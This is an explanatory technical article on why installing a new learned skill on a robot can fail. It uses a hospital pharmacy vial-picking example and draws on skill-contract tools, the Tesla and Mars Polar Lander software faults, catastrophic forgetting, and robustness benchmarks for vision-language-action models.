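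Comparing the modules' commands without running the sequence would take less work, but a large difference in behaviour need not be the one that matters. An engineer using this method might treat a new version as safe to install if its commands were nearly the same as the old one's, and look more closely if they were unusual. The researchers measured how far each module's commands were from those of the other three versions of the same module. D's reach module, which decided the outcome, was only the third most unusual of the four reach modules and the seventh most unusual of all 16 modules. The most unusual reach module was B's, which succeeded alone in 3 per cent of episodes. These results come from a single task with a single decisive module, so they show only that such a mismatch can occur.

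The researchers also looked for an explanation in the hand-off itself, recording the state of the arms and the peg at the end of the reach phase in 120 episodes for each module. They had expected that the best module, D's, might end in a wider range of states, so that later modules would start from familiar states. Its end states covered a narrower range than those of its siblings on average, and C's covered a narrower range still. D's module came second of four for both smoothness of movement and path length. None of these measurements singles it out, and none tests the central question of whether the next module can succeed from those end states.

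A second task, in which one simulated arm opens a door, gave a similar result, though with weaker evidence. One grasp module succeeded alone in 73.3 per cent of 30 episodes, and each of the other three in at most 3.3 per cent. When the researchers put the strong module into a set that had always failed, success rose to 83.3 per cent. But only this set, out of four, showed the effect. Two of the others succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time with any grasp module, and in the remaining one the differences were small enough to be chance.

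The failing set also received a place module that could open the door by itself in 80 per cent of episodes, but the set still failed every time. Qin and colleagues conclude that a strong module helps only if it acts early enough to affect the outcome. They could not look for the effect on their other five tasks, because every module always succeeded on one and always failed on the other four.

### Four modules that took turns by the clock

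D's reach module completed the whole peg-insertion task alone in 88 per cent of episodes, which is odd because a reach module should only bring the arms into position and stop. On the other task, three of the four reach modules opened the door alone at least 96 per cent of the time.

The same research group gives a likely explanation in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. The documentation of their robot software described four modules, each covering one phase of the peg task, but when Qin and colleagues read the code, they found that the phase labels had no effect on training. Every module had practised the whole task from the normal starting position. The task has no commands for opening or closing a gripper, so a "grasp" module could not grasp anything. During a test, a timer switched modules about every 62 steps, cycling through all four twice in each 500-step episode.

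The module-swap study probably used the same kind of module, a whole-task policy, although its text never calls the modules that and describes an ending condition for each. The researchers scored each module by its success at the whole task, cut off the reach phase after 62 steps, used the same four random seeds, and linked to the same simulation code. This evidence is strong but circumstantial.

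If each module had learned the whole task, the swap study says less about hand-offs between separately trained skills than it first appears to. It would show what happens when four policies take turns at a task that each can attempt in full, and one is much better than the rest. A module's score when run alone would then be a less surprising predictor of the sequence's success, since both measure how well whole-task policies insert the peg. The hospital could not make the same prediction for its vial skill, because a skill that only grasps will never put a vial in a tray, and its success when run alone would have to be defined differently. The experiment still shows that replacing one network in an otherwise unchanged sequence can raise or lower success by more than 50 points, and that neither the average change nor the distance between behaviours predicts this.

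The clock provides more direct evidence of what a badly timed hand-off can do. For comparison, Qin and colleagues trained a single policy for as many steps as the four modules together. Over the first eight rounds of training, the single policy had the peg in the correct position at some point in 68.8 per cent of its test episodes, and the rotating modules in 28.0 per cent. An episode counted as a success only if the peg was still there at the final step. Averaged over four training runs, the single policy held the position to the end in 73.4 per cent of the episodes that reached it, and the rotating modules in 2.3 per cent. In total, the rotating modules reached the position in 269 episodes and held it to the end in six.

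The schedule offers a simple explanation. Whichever module inserted the peg lost control when its window ended, even though the task was done. The next module had practised only from the normal start, so it had never been trained to leave a finished task alone. A planner trained to imitate the schedule did somewhat better, with a share of 0.119, but most of that came from one of its four training runs.

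In the terms of the options framework, the clock had replaced the termination condition β. The researchers restored a simple version of it: the module in control when the peg first reached the correct position kept control until the end of the episode. They did not retrain anything. The table gives the share of episodes that held the position, among those that had reached it:

| Training run (seed) | Clock decides | Successful module keeps control |
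|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.071 | 0.556 |
| 42 | 0.375 | 0.462 |
| 123 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| 2024 | 0.000 | 0.600 |

All four training runs improved, and average success over all episodes rose from 3.3 to 26.7 per cent. However, four runs are too few for even a unanimous result to reach the usual level of statistical significance, and the starting positions differed between the two rules. Under the new rule, the robot still lost the position without any hand-off in 24 of the 56 episodes that reached it. A real robot would also have to estimate from its sensors when the peg is in place, information that is directly available in simulation.

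Both studies used simulations and come from one research group, and neither tests modules that learned separate parts of a task. They therefore provide limited direct evidence about ordinary skill sequences. The clock result does show how much can depend on the ending condition.

### Declared start and end conditions

The main remedy is to write the conditions down so that software can check them. A skill contract lists what must be true before a skill starts, while it runs and after it ends. SkiROS2, a platform for building robot programs out of skills, requires a contract for every skill. *EzSkiROS* (Rizwan, Caldas and colleagues, 2023) added a tool that checks these contracts for mistakes when the robot's software is launched, before the robot moves.

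One example is a skill for picking up an object. Before it starts, the object must be at a known location, the robot must be at the workstation that contains this location, and the gripper must be at its start pose without the object. Afterwards, the object must be in the gripper and no longer at the location. If a condition fails at run time, SkiROS2 does not start the skill. It can also use the conditions to fill in missing details, such as which arm to move, from the information it has about the gripper.

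SkiROS2 checks the conditions against a world model, the robot's stored description of the objects around it and how they relate. An ontology specifies which kinds of object exist and which relations are possible between them. For example, it allows an object to have a pose from which the robot may grasp it, but not to have a gripper.

EzSkiROS uses these rules to catch errors early. It runs the part of the program that declares the conditions, but replaces the real robot and objects with stand-ins that record which relations the program uses. In one example, a developer means to require that the robot is close to a coffee table, but mistakenly writes that the table is part of the robot. The ontology allows only devices to be part of a robot, and a table is furniture, so EzSkiROS reports an error at launch. Without this check, the mistake might have stayed hidden until the robot had driven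 to the table.

Rizwan and colleagues found such mistakes even in the work of expert developers. They showed seven developers a video of the tool, and all seven said it would have helped them. None had yet written a skill with it, so the survey does not measure how many failures the tool prevents. *Programming for Reliability and Safety in Robotics* (Rizwan, 2024) extends the checks to behaviour trees, which programmers use to combine skills into longer tasks. Rizwan points out that developers who add a component have to make sure that each part works on its own and that all the parts work together.

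Contracts would help the pharmacy. If the placing skill's contract requires a cardboard box and the vial skill's contract guarantees a glass vial, an engineer or a program that compares the two can find the mismatch before the robot picks up anything. The launch check in EzSkiROS is more limited. It finds misspelt names and impossible relations, but SkiROS2 has to check later whether a condition is true, because that depends on the state of the robot at the time.

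### What a contract misses in a learned skill

A contract usually describes the world in yes-or-no statements, while a neural network also reacts to details that those statements leave out. In an example from Rizwan and colleagues, a driving skill navigates to its target and then records in the world model that the robot is "at" this location. The next skill can check this record, but the record does not show that the base stopped four centimetres from its target. Similarly, "the gripper contains the vial" is true whether the vial hangs straight or at a slant.

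The developer of a hand-written skill can often add the missing detail, because the code shows what the skill depends on. For a learned skill, she would first have to find out which details matter. The supplier may declare in good faith that the vial skill can start whenever the vial is in view. But the network may work only when the vial is in the left half of the image, because it was there in nearly every demonstration. A launch check will not find this error, because the declaration contains no misspelling or impossible relation.

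A skill can also change while its contract stays the same. The four reach modules in the swap study had the same job, inputs and outputs, so they could have shared one contract, but sequences that contained them succeeded in 0 to 77 per cent of episodes. Qin and colleagues note that two versions with identical interfaces can produce very different results in a sequence. In the study with the clock, the documentation amounted to a false contract because it assigned each module a phase, but nothing in the training made the module keep to it. Qin and colleagues planned for the software to check that modules were compatible before combining them, but the released version did not include this check.

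Contracts for learned skills would be more useful if they included measured ranges. The supplier could test the vial skill from many base positions and report that it works reliably up to two centimetres from the mark, and that the vial then hangs at most ten degrees from vertical. The hospital's planner could repeat the driving skill if the robot stops more than two centimetres from the mark, and the developer of the placing skill could prepare for vials tilted by up to ten degrees. The supplier would have to measure the ranges again each time the network is retrained, and they would still not cover conditions that nobody thought to vary, such as the brightness of the lamp.

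## Conflicts with the software and skills already on the robot

Two skills can interfere with each other even if neither takes over from the other. Engineers call this a feature interaction when the two functions work separately but misbehave together. Telephone engineers met the problem when they began to add services to ordinary phone lines, and *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, a 2021 paper on combining machine-learning models, repeats their standard example. Call waiting tells a customer who is already on the phone that someone else is ringing. Call forwarding sends a call that reaches a busy line to another number. A customer who has both services has given the exchange two incompatible instructions for the same call.

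In a hand-off failure, one skill finishes and the next can't work from the state it left. In a feature interaction, the parts run at the same time or share something, such as a processor, a camera or a set of network weights. The vial skill can therefore disturb a program that never runs directly before or after it, or a safety filter can block half of a movement the skill needs to complete.

The most obvious thing two functions can share is a motor. If both command the same arm, the host system usually carries out one function and disables the other. Chu (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, calls this "winner-takes-all" and objects that the disabled function may be important too. In case studies with drones, Chu instead temporarily weakens the requirements of conflicting functions until they are compatible. Designers also choose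 when to deal with conflicts. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) contrasts designers who try to find and remove every conflict beforehand with those who expect conflicts and settle them as they occur.

The vial skill's permissions prevent it from controlling the wheels at the same time as the driving skill, but they do not cover the processor, the camera's view or the planner's choices, where conflicts are harder to see.

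### Competition for computing time

Suppose the pharmacy robot has a single graphics processor, which finishes one job before it starts the next. A program that detects people uses it for 40 milliseconds per camera image, and the host stops the arm when the program detects a hand within reach. The new vial network uses the processor for 120 milliseconds per movement. If the pharmacist reaches into the cabinet just after the vial network starts a calculation, the image of her hand is delayed by 120 milliseconds, and the host receives the detection after 160 milliseconds instead of 40. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels six centimetres further in the extra time.

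The supplier could not have seen this delay in a laboratory where the vial network ran alone on the processor. The hospital could miss it too, unless someone happened to reach in during a trial just as the delay occurred. An engineer can reserve computing time for the person detector, but the vial network may then run more slowly than it did in the supplier's tests, and the arm will follow movements calculated from older images.

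### Tesla's update of October 2021

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), submitted to the US road-safety regulator, describes a fault in software version 2021.36.5.2, which the company released on 23 October 2021 to customers who were testing its driving software. The fault could occur after a car woke from Sentry Mode, which watches the surroundings of a parked car, or Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready to move by remote command. In both modes, one of two onboard chips sleeps to save power. When the car woke, communication between the chips could fail. The video networks on one chip then ran less regularly than they should and could calculate a negative velocity for other vehicles. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked by themselves.

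Tesla did not explain how irregular timing leads to a negative velocity, but simple arithmetic suggests one way. Suppose a car drives at 25 metres per second behind another at 20, so the gap shrinks by one metre in 0.2 seconds. If the network skips several images but the software still assumes that 1/30 of a second has passed, it calculates the speed of the car in front as

25 − 1 ÷ (1/30) = −5 metres per second

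instead of

25 − 1 ÷ 0.2 = 20 metres per second

The car in front then appears to be coming towards the driver.

Customers began to report false braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, returned to an earlier version of the software, or did both. By the evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably, and on Monday morning they began to send out a corrected version. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. (*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* concerns a separate problem, in which cars slowed unexpectedly under cruise control and similar functions.)

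The cause was a broken connection rather than an overloaded processor, but here too the networks produced wrong outputs because they did not run on time. The fault was not random, since the engineers could trigger it once they knew the sequence of events. The response was quick, but it left some cars without automatic emergency braking until the corrected version arrived.

In a newer Tesla recall, software version 2026.8.6 could also delay the rear camera image when the driver shifted into reverse, according to Fox Business' *Tesla recalls more than 218K vehicles over rearview image issue*. All 218,868 cars had a computer that Tesla stopped producing in January 2024. The new software may have overloaded the old hardware, but Fox Business gives no cause.

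### Different assumptions about the same robot

Skills can also conflict because their developers made different assumptions about the robot. Suppose a technician moves the wrist camera by two centimetres to give the vial skill a better view, and updates the camera position that this skill uses. The label scanner has its own copy of the old position. The robot now grips vials correctly but holds every label two centimetres from where the scanner looks for it. Mismatched units can cause similar problems. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a contractor supplied navigation data in English units that the navigators assumed were metric.

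Robots also need a consistent way to move. A program called an inverse-kinematics solver calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given place, and there is often more than one answer. For example, if a flat arm has two 40-centimetre links and the target is 40 centimetres from the shoulder, the links and the line to the target form an equilateral triangle. The upper link can then point 60 degrees to the left or right of the target. The gripper ends up in the same place either way, but the elbow is on the opposite side.

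Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ReSkill*, where an AI coding agent wrote and revised robot programs from a library of skills. The early programs used a generic solver that did not start its search from the arm's current joint angles. It often jumped between different kinds of answer, and some answers lay outside the real joint limits and swung the arm backward. Planning a movement failed or took several hundred seconds. The researchers replaced the solver with one that starts from the current angles and stays within the joint limits, and used it for both planning and execution. Planning then took 1 to 15 seconds, and the other skills did not have to change.

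The solver itself was faulty here, but the remedy, a shared solver, also prevents clashes between parts that each work correctly. For example, if the host checks a path with the elbow on the left but a new skill's own solver puts it on the right, the gripper will reach the approved place while the elbow hits the cabinet door. With a shared solver, the check and the movement agree, although a bad update to the solver can then affect every skill that uses it.

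Programs on a robot also share its sensors. One rule that Sun and colleagues' agent carried from task to task was to move both arms out of the head camera's view before looking at the table. A new skill that holds an arm in front of this camera may work perfectly itself but prevent other programs from detecting the objects they need.

The host's response to a failure also contains assumptions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from the group behind the module-swap experiment, checks whether the planner can still call a new version, whether existing rules still constrain it, whether its behaviour has become worse, and whether the old ways of stopping and recovering still work. The pharmacy robot might fail the last check if its routine after a bad pick is to open the gripper and pull back the arm, which does little harm with a cardboard box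 but could break a glass vial.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it entered the Martian atmosphere. The lander had no learned skills, but two of its functions involved the same sensors. One unfolded the three landing legs during the descent, and the other used a magnetic sensor in each leg to detect touchdown and then shut down the engines. According to bad.technology's *Mars Polar Lander Lost*, the unfolding legs probably shook the sensors, causing brief false signals that the software registered as a touchdown. The software would then have shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The lander would have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*.

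Unfolding the legs and stopping the engines after touchdown were both necessary, but one function produced a signal that the other misread. Engineers did not prevent this, even though they could read the whole program.

JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) found compelling evidence that the engines had shut down too early, but there was no flight data to confirm it. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes that the review board considered plausible, including damage to the heat shield from a small meteoroid and a landing site that the lander could not survive.

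### A larger menu for the planner

A new skill can change what the robot does even on jobs it already did well, because the planner has one more skill to choose from. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes how a planner uses each skill's declared start conditions and effects to find a sequence that reaches the goal. A planner that can work out how to bring a book to a sofa can also work out how to bring a book and a vase, although nobody wrote a procedure for both. But it can also use a new skill in ways its supplier never considered.

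Suppose the pharmacy keeps some spare boxes of medicine in the glass-vial cabinet, which is closer than the open shelves. The supplier of the vial skill thought only of vials, so it declared that the skill leaves "the requested item" in the gripper. The next time a ward orders a boxed medicine, the planner chooses the vial skill because the route is shorter, and the robot tries to grip a cardboard box using a network trained on glass vials. The old box skill has not changed and would still pass all its tests, but the robot no longer uses it for this order.

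An engineer can fix this declaration by writing "vial" instead of "item", but other gaps may remain. Quartey's method trains skills to predict their effects along with their movements, so that the planner can monitor progress and replan.

Having more skills to choose from also makes a planner more likely to overestimate its chance of success. Suppose several skills can do the same job equally well, but each reported success rate is either ten percentage points too high or ten too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. The planner chooses the skill with the highest reported rate. The chance that this rate is too high is 50 per cent with one skill, 75 per cent with two and 97 per cent with five, because the planner avoids an overestimate only if all the rates are too low. Adding skills therefore makes its estimates less reliable even if each new report is as accurate as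 the old ones.

### Training that changes old skills

Many VLAs use one network for all their skills, and a supplier can add a skill by training that network on new demonstrations. If the demonstrations cover only the new task, the network can lose its old skills because nothing in the training preserves them. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights is enough to see how it happens:

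output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

For the old task, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 2, so the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 work. For the new task, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the output should be 3. Training on the new task raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. The output for the old task is now 4. The weights 3 and −1 would have worked for both tasks, but training on the new task alone doesn't move w₂ towards −1. Experience replay does this by mixing stored examples of the old tasks into the new training data.

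Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, tested this with π0.5 on real robot arms. They trained it on five single-arm tasks in a row and scored each task out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps. After all five, the newest task scored 85, the first scored 20 and the second scored 0. The average was 31.4, compared with 86.9 in the single-task baseline. Five two-arm tasks averaged 38.3, compared with a baseline of 88.0. With experience replay, the average rose to 97.2 for both groups.

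*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) sounds like the opposite finding. Its experiments used π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on the simulated LIBERO tasks. Both models forgot almost nothing, but only with replay. The table includes these results and a later study of π0. It gives the average drop on old tasks in percentage points, or in score points for the real arms, and a negative number means that the old tasks improved:

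| Model and test conditions | Old examples replayed? | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| π0 and GR00T N1.5, simulated | No | 56 to 76 |
| π0 and GR00T N1.5, simulated | Yes | −7 to 6 |
| π0.5, real arms | No | 69 and 81 |
| π0.5, real arms | Yes | −2 and −2 |
| π0, simulated, familiar scenes | Yes | −4 to 3 |
| π0, simulated, changed scenes | Yes | 16 to 48 |

The studies calculate the average in slightly different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Including old examples in the training matters far more than using a real robot.

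Large pretrained models need fewer old examples to retain earlier skills. In the LIBERO experiments with 100 stored samples per task, or 2 per cent of the data, the two VLAs lost about 10 to 20 points and the smaller policies lost 40 to 50. With 10 samples per task, all of them forgot nearly everything. But if the hospital trains a purchased network on its own cabinet, it may have none of the supplier's demonstrations to replay.

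Replay may not always be necessary. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier work in simulation in which large pretrained models learned tasks in sequence without serious forgetting when trained with reinforcement learning and small sets of added weights. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) calls such models "natural continual learners".

Zhu and colleagues give several reasons why simulations may understate forgetting. The simulated tasks resemble one another, and the model's original training may have included them. Researchers also often calculate the scale of the robot's movements from all tasks in advance, which a supplier can't do for skills that don't exist yet. If a new task changes the scale, the same network output produces a different movement, as with the action scale of the H2 humanoid.

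The last two rows of the table come from *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* by Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026). They trained π0 with replay and confirmed that it still did the old tasks well in familiar scenes. Then they changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the arm's starting position. The model did worse in these changed scenes even just after learning a task, and after it had learned one or two more tasks, its success there often fell to nearly zero. An engineer who repeated only the original tests would have concluded that the old skills were intact.

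Some of the lost ability seems to be recoverable. In the LIBERO experiments of March 2026, a little retraining restored performance on old tasks. Ruiz and colleagues could still read the positions of the gripper and the object from the network's activations in changed scenes, but not with a method fitted to familiar scenes. They suggest that the information is still there in a form that the rest of the network no longer processes correctly. Retraining would help a supplier who notices the problem, but not a hospital that is already using the model.

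### Adapters

An adapter avoids much of this by leaving the original weights alone. Training changes only a small set of added weights. In the common form that *ProtoAda* (2026) uses, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, one layer of the network calculates

output = W × h + B × A × h

where h is the input, W contains the original weights, and A and B contain the new ones. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. A can have 8 rows and B 8 columns, which makes 16,000 new numbers in total. When the adapter is off, the robot has exactly the same network as before.

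If each skill has its own adapter, the system has to choose between them. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes a system that came second in a robotics competition and has separate adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing. One part of the system predicts which skill the robot needs, and a router activates the matching adapter. If the prediction is wrong, the robot may try to open a drawer with the weights for closing it. Each new adapter gives the router another wrong option, much as a new skill does for the planner.

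Methods that isolate skills from one another also leave the robot with more to store or compute at run time (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *OrthoSkillVLA*). On the pharmacy robot, trying to protect the old skills this way could therefore delay the person detector.

Developers can merge several adapters into one network instead, but then each affects the others. With two merged adapters, the layer calculates

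output = W × h + B₁ × A₁ × h + B₂ × A₂ × h

While the robot performs the first skill, the second adapter still changes the output unless its contribution happens to be zero. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes a way to limit this interference in language models. A new adapter may use the same inputs as the old ones but may not change the part of the output that the old ones control. The paper does not test whether this also protects a robot's movements.

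### How many combinations there are

Suppose the pharmacy robot has 20 skills and the vial skill is the 21st. It can come before or after each of the others, which makes 2 × 20 = 40 new ordered pairs. In a sequence of three different skills, it can take any of three positions, with 20 choices for one of the remaining places and 19 for the other:

3 × 20 × 19 = 1,140

Trying each of these sequences 100 times, at two minutes per trial, would take the hospital more than five months without a break. Order does not matter for skills that run at the same time, so there are 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three. The total number of groups of all sizes doubles with each added skill. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) describes this growth as exponential and proposes narrowing the search by first finding which functions cause an unwanted effect.

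Most combinations of skills never occur. The pharmacy robot does not need to scan a label, pick up a vial and then scan another label with the vial still in its gripper. In normal use, the vial skill nearly always runs after the driving skill and before the label scan. An engineer should test this sequence first and can ignore many others.

But the hospital can't get a full list of likely combinations from its old records, because the planner may choose differently once the vial skill is available. Unusual sequences are also more likely when something has already gone wrong and the robot is trying to recover. Even rare combinations can occur regularly in heavy use. If a robot picks 200 vials a day, a combination that occurs once in 10,000 picks will appear about every 50 days. In a fleet of 100 robots, it will appear about twice a day. Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars, so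 a brief trial with ten cars might well have found nothing.

Engineers can also reduce the number of combinations they check by checking only pairs. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) argues that when three functions interact through shared parts of a program, an engineer can find the interaction by looking at two functions at a time. This works for variables that appear in the code, but not for every shared resource. If three programs each need 40 per cent of the processor, any two can run together, but all three would need 120 per cent.

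The hospital can also make some combinations impossible. If its planner may call the vial skill only after driving and before the label scan, just two of the 40 new pairs remain. A separate processor for the person detector would remove that conflict over computing time. These measures make the robot less flexible and more expensive, but they don't require anyone to predict what the vial network will do.

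## Unfamiliar situations

Even if the vial skill has a processor to itself and always starts after the right skill, it can meet situations its training did not cover. Such a distribution shift can affect what the robot sees, how objects respond when it touches them, or what it should do. A skill that copes with one of these changes may still fail under another.

### New appearance, new physics, new demands

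Suppose the afternoon sun puts a patch of glare on the cabinet. This is a change of appearance. The vial is in its usual place and the right movement is the same, but the camera image differs from every image in the demonstrations. The network may mistake the edge of the glare for the edge of a vial.

A heavier vial changes the physical conditions. Two fingers that each press with a force F can hold a weight of at most 2 × μ × F, where μ is the friction coefficient between finger and glass. With μ = 0.3 and a force of 2 newtons, this is

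2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 newtons

or the weight of about 120 grams. A vial of 100 grams stays in the gripper and one of 150 grams slips out, even if the two look identical to the camera.

If a patient leans over the counter and puts a hand in front of the shelf, the task changes, because the robot should now wait or go round the hand. If the supplier recorded every demonstration in an empty laboratory, none of them showed the robot how to do either. The hand also changes the image, but even a network that recognised it perfectly would have no training in how to respond.

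### How small errors grow

A skill's own mistakes can also create an unfamiliar situation. The supplier trained the vial skill by imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Suppose the gripper drifts two millimetres too far left. A skilled demonstrator almost never did this, so the next camera image lies slightly outside the training data, and the next movement is more likely to be wrong. Soon the gripper is five millimetres off and tilts the neighbouring vial. The demonstrations include no tilted vials, so they do not show how to back away from one.

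Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and ε the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. If no step can cost more than 1, then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + ε × T²

If a policy has a 0.001 chance of making a mistake at each step (ε) and a run lasts 500 steps (T), it makes on average 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 mistakes per run, as long as it stays in situations the demonstrator encountered. If each mistake affected only its own step, an average of at most 0.5 steps per run would go wrong. But a mistake can spoil every step after it, up to 500 steps, so the average could be as high as 0.5 × 500 = 250 steps per run.

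The figure of 250 is an upper limit, and most skills will do better. Suppose the policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from the first one. About 39 per cent of runs then go wrong, and the average run has 107 bad steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that for some problems the total error does grow with the square of T, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions.

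The bound uses the value of ε from the demonstrator's situations, which for the vial skill means the supplier's cabinet. In the hospital, ε may be larger from the first step, and the formula does not help estimate it.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The robot runs the policy, an expert marks what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and retrain the policy. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then at most u × ε × T, where ε now refers to the situations the policy itself reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to this cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 4, the limit in the example is 2 instead of 250. But if the mistake breaks the vial, even an expert can't recover, and u can be as large as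 T.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that plain imitation can achieve a cost that grows only in proportion to T. Their proof requires a training method that heavily penalises the policy for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability. It also assumes a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a network that can represent this behaviour exactly.

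The 2010 bound is hard to apply to robot arms because it counts each action as either right or wrong. An arm's movement almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly, so researchers measure the size of the error instead. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a deviation of 0.01 millimetres that grows by 10 per cent per step reaches almost 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

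Many VLAs predict a chunk of several actions and carry it out before they use another camera image. Zhang and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth if the system is stable without the policy's feedback. Stable here means that two arms given the same commands from slightly different positions end up closer together. A controller that pulls the arm towards each commanded position usually provides this stability. While a chunk runs, the network cannot react to its own drift, so it can't amplify it.

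For systems that are not stable in this way, no training method can rule out exponential growth if the data contain only the demonstrator's normal runs. Zhang and colleagues solve this by slightly disturbing the demonstrator's movements during recording, so that the data also contain recoveries.

Action chunks delay the robot's response when a hand appears. If a chunk lasts half a second and the arm moves at half a metre per second, the arm travels 25 centimetres before the policy can respond to a new image.

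### Robustness tests in 2025

Researchers usually measure how well a skill works when conditions change by altering one thing in a simulator and counting how often the skill still succeeds. The standard LIBERO test hardly changes anything. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by distances too small to see.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of them:

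| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but that understates the change to the camera, which they moved up to twice as far away. The low scores for the starting pose are more worrying for a newly installed skill, because each preceding skill may leave the arm in a different pose.

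When the room camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with both room and wrist cameras succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time, compared with only 16.8 per cent for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its close-up view changes much less.

The fairly good scores for reworded instructions seem to reflect a model that largely ignores the instructions. When the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks of picking out an object. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object.

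Zhou and colleagues found that success also collapsed when they moved the objects further than the standard test does. In one trial they removed the bottle of salad dressing, and the robot still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. In another, it picked up the bottle when given the instruction "xxx". The researchers concluded that the models had memorised their movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, says that such examples alone do not establish memorisation.

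More varied training helped considerably, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues retrained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied simulated runs. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the starting pose was new.

### Newer models

These scores are already out of date. The best unmodified model of 2025 reached 69.6 per cent overall on the LIBERO-Plus tasks, while *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its own model and about 86 per cent for π0.5. With a new starting pose, the new model succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with at most 46.2 per cent for the models in the original benchmark table. ΔWAM is a world-action model, so it also learns to predict how the scene will develop.

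Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in real homes absent from its training data. The company ran this test itself, and mistakes in tidying do less harm than mistakes in handling drugs, but the result shows that a learned skill can work in a building its developers never used for training.

Harder tests still find large losses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* evaluated 17 policies on eight simulated tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the run and 20 made while the robot was moving. All the policies got worse. These are the average success rates, in per cent, for six of them:

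| Policy | No change | Changed before the run | Changed during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 when nothing changed but lower in both other columns, so a buyer who compared only the normal scores would have chosen the less robust policy. The averages also depend on how severe the researchers made each change, which is one reason π0.5 can score about 86 per cent in one benchmark and 67 in another. Even on the unchanged tasks, π0 scored 94.2 per cent in a 2025 study and 63.8 per cent here. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

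In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of individual disturbances by running seven VLAs 93,800 times in simulation, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models' success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to a third of the normal rate on average. Delaying movements reduced it to just under half.

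Performance declined differently from model to model. π0.5 kept 67 per cent of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36 per cent under medium blur and less than 1 per cent under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68 per cent at all three strengths. When Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instruction, two models failed almost completely even at the mildest level, while the other five kept at least 60 per cent. An engineer who tests the vial skill on slightly blurred images can't assume that somewhat stronger blur will reduce its success rate only a little.

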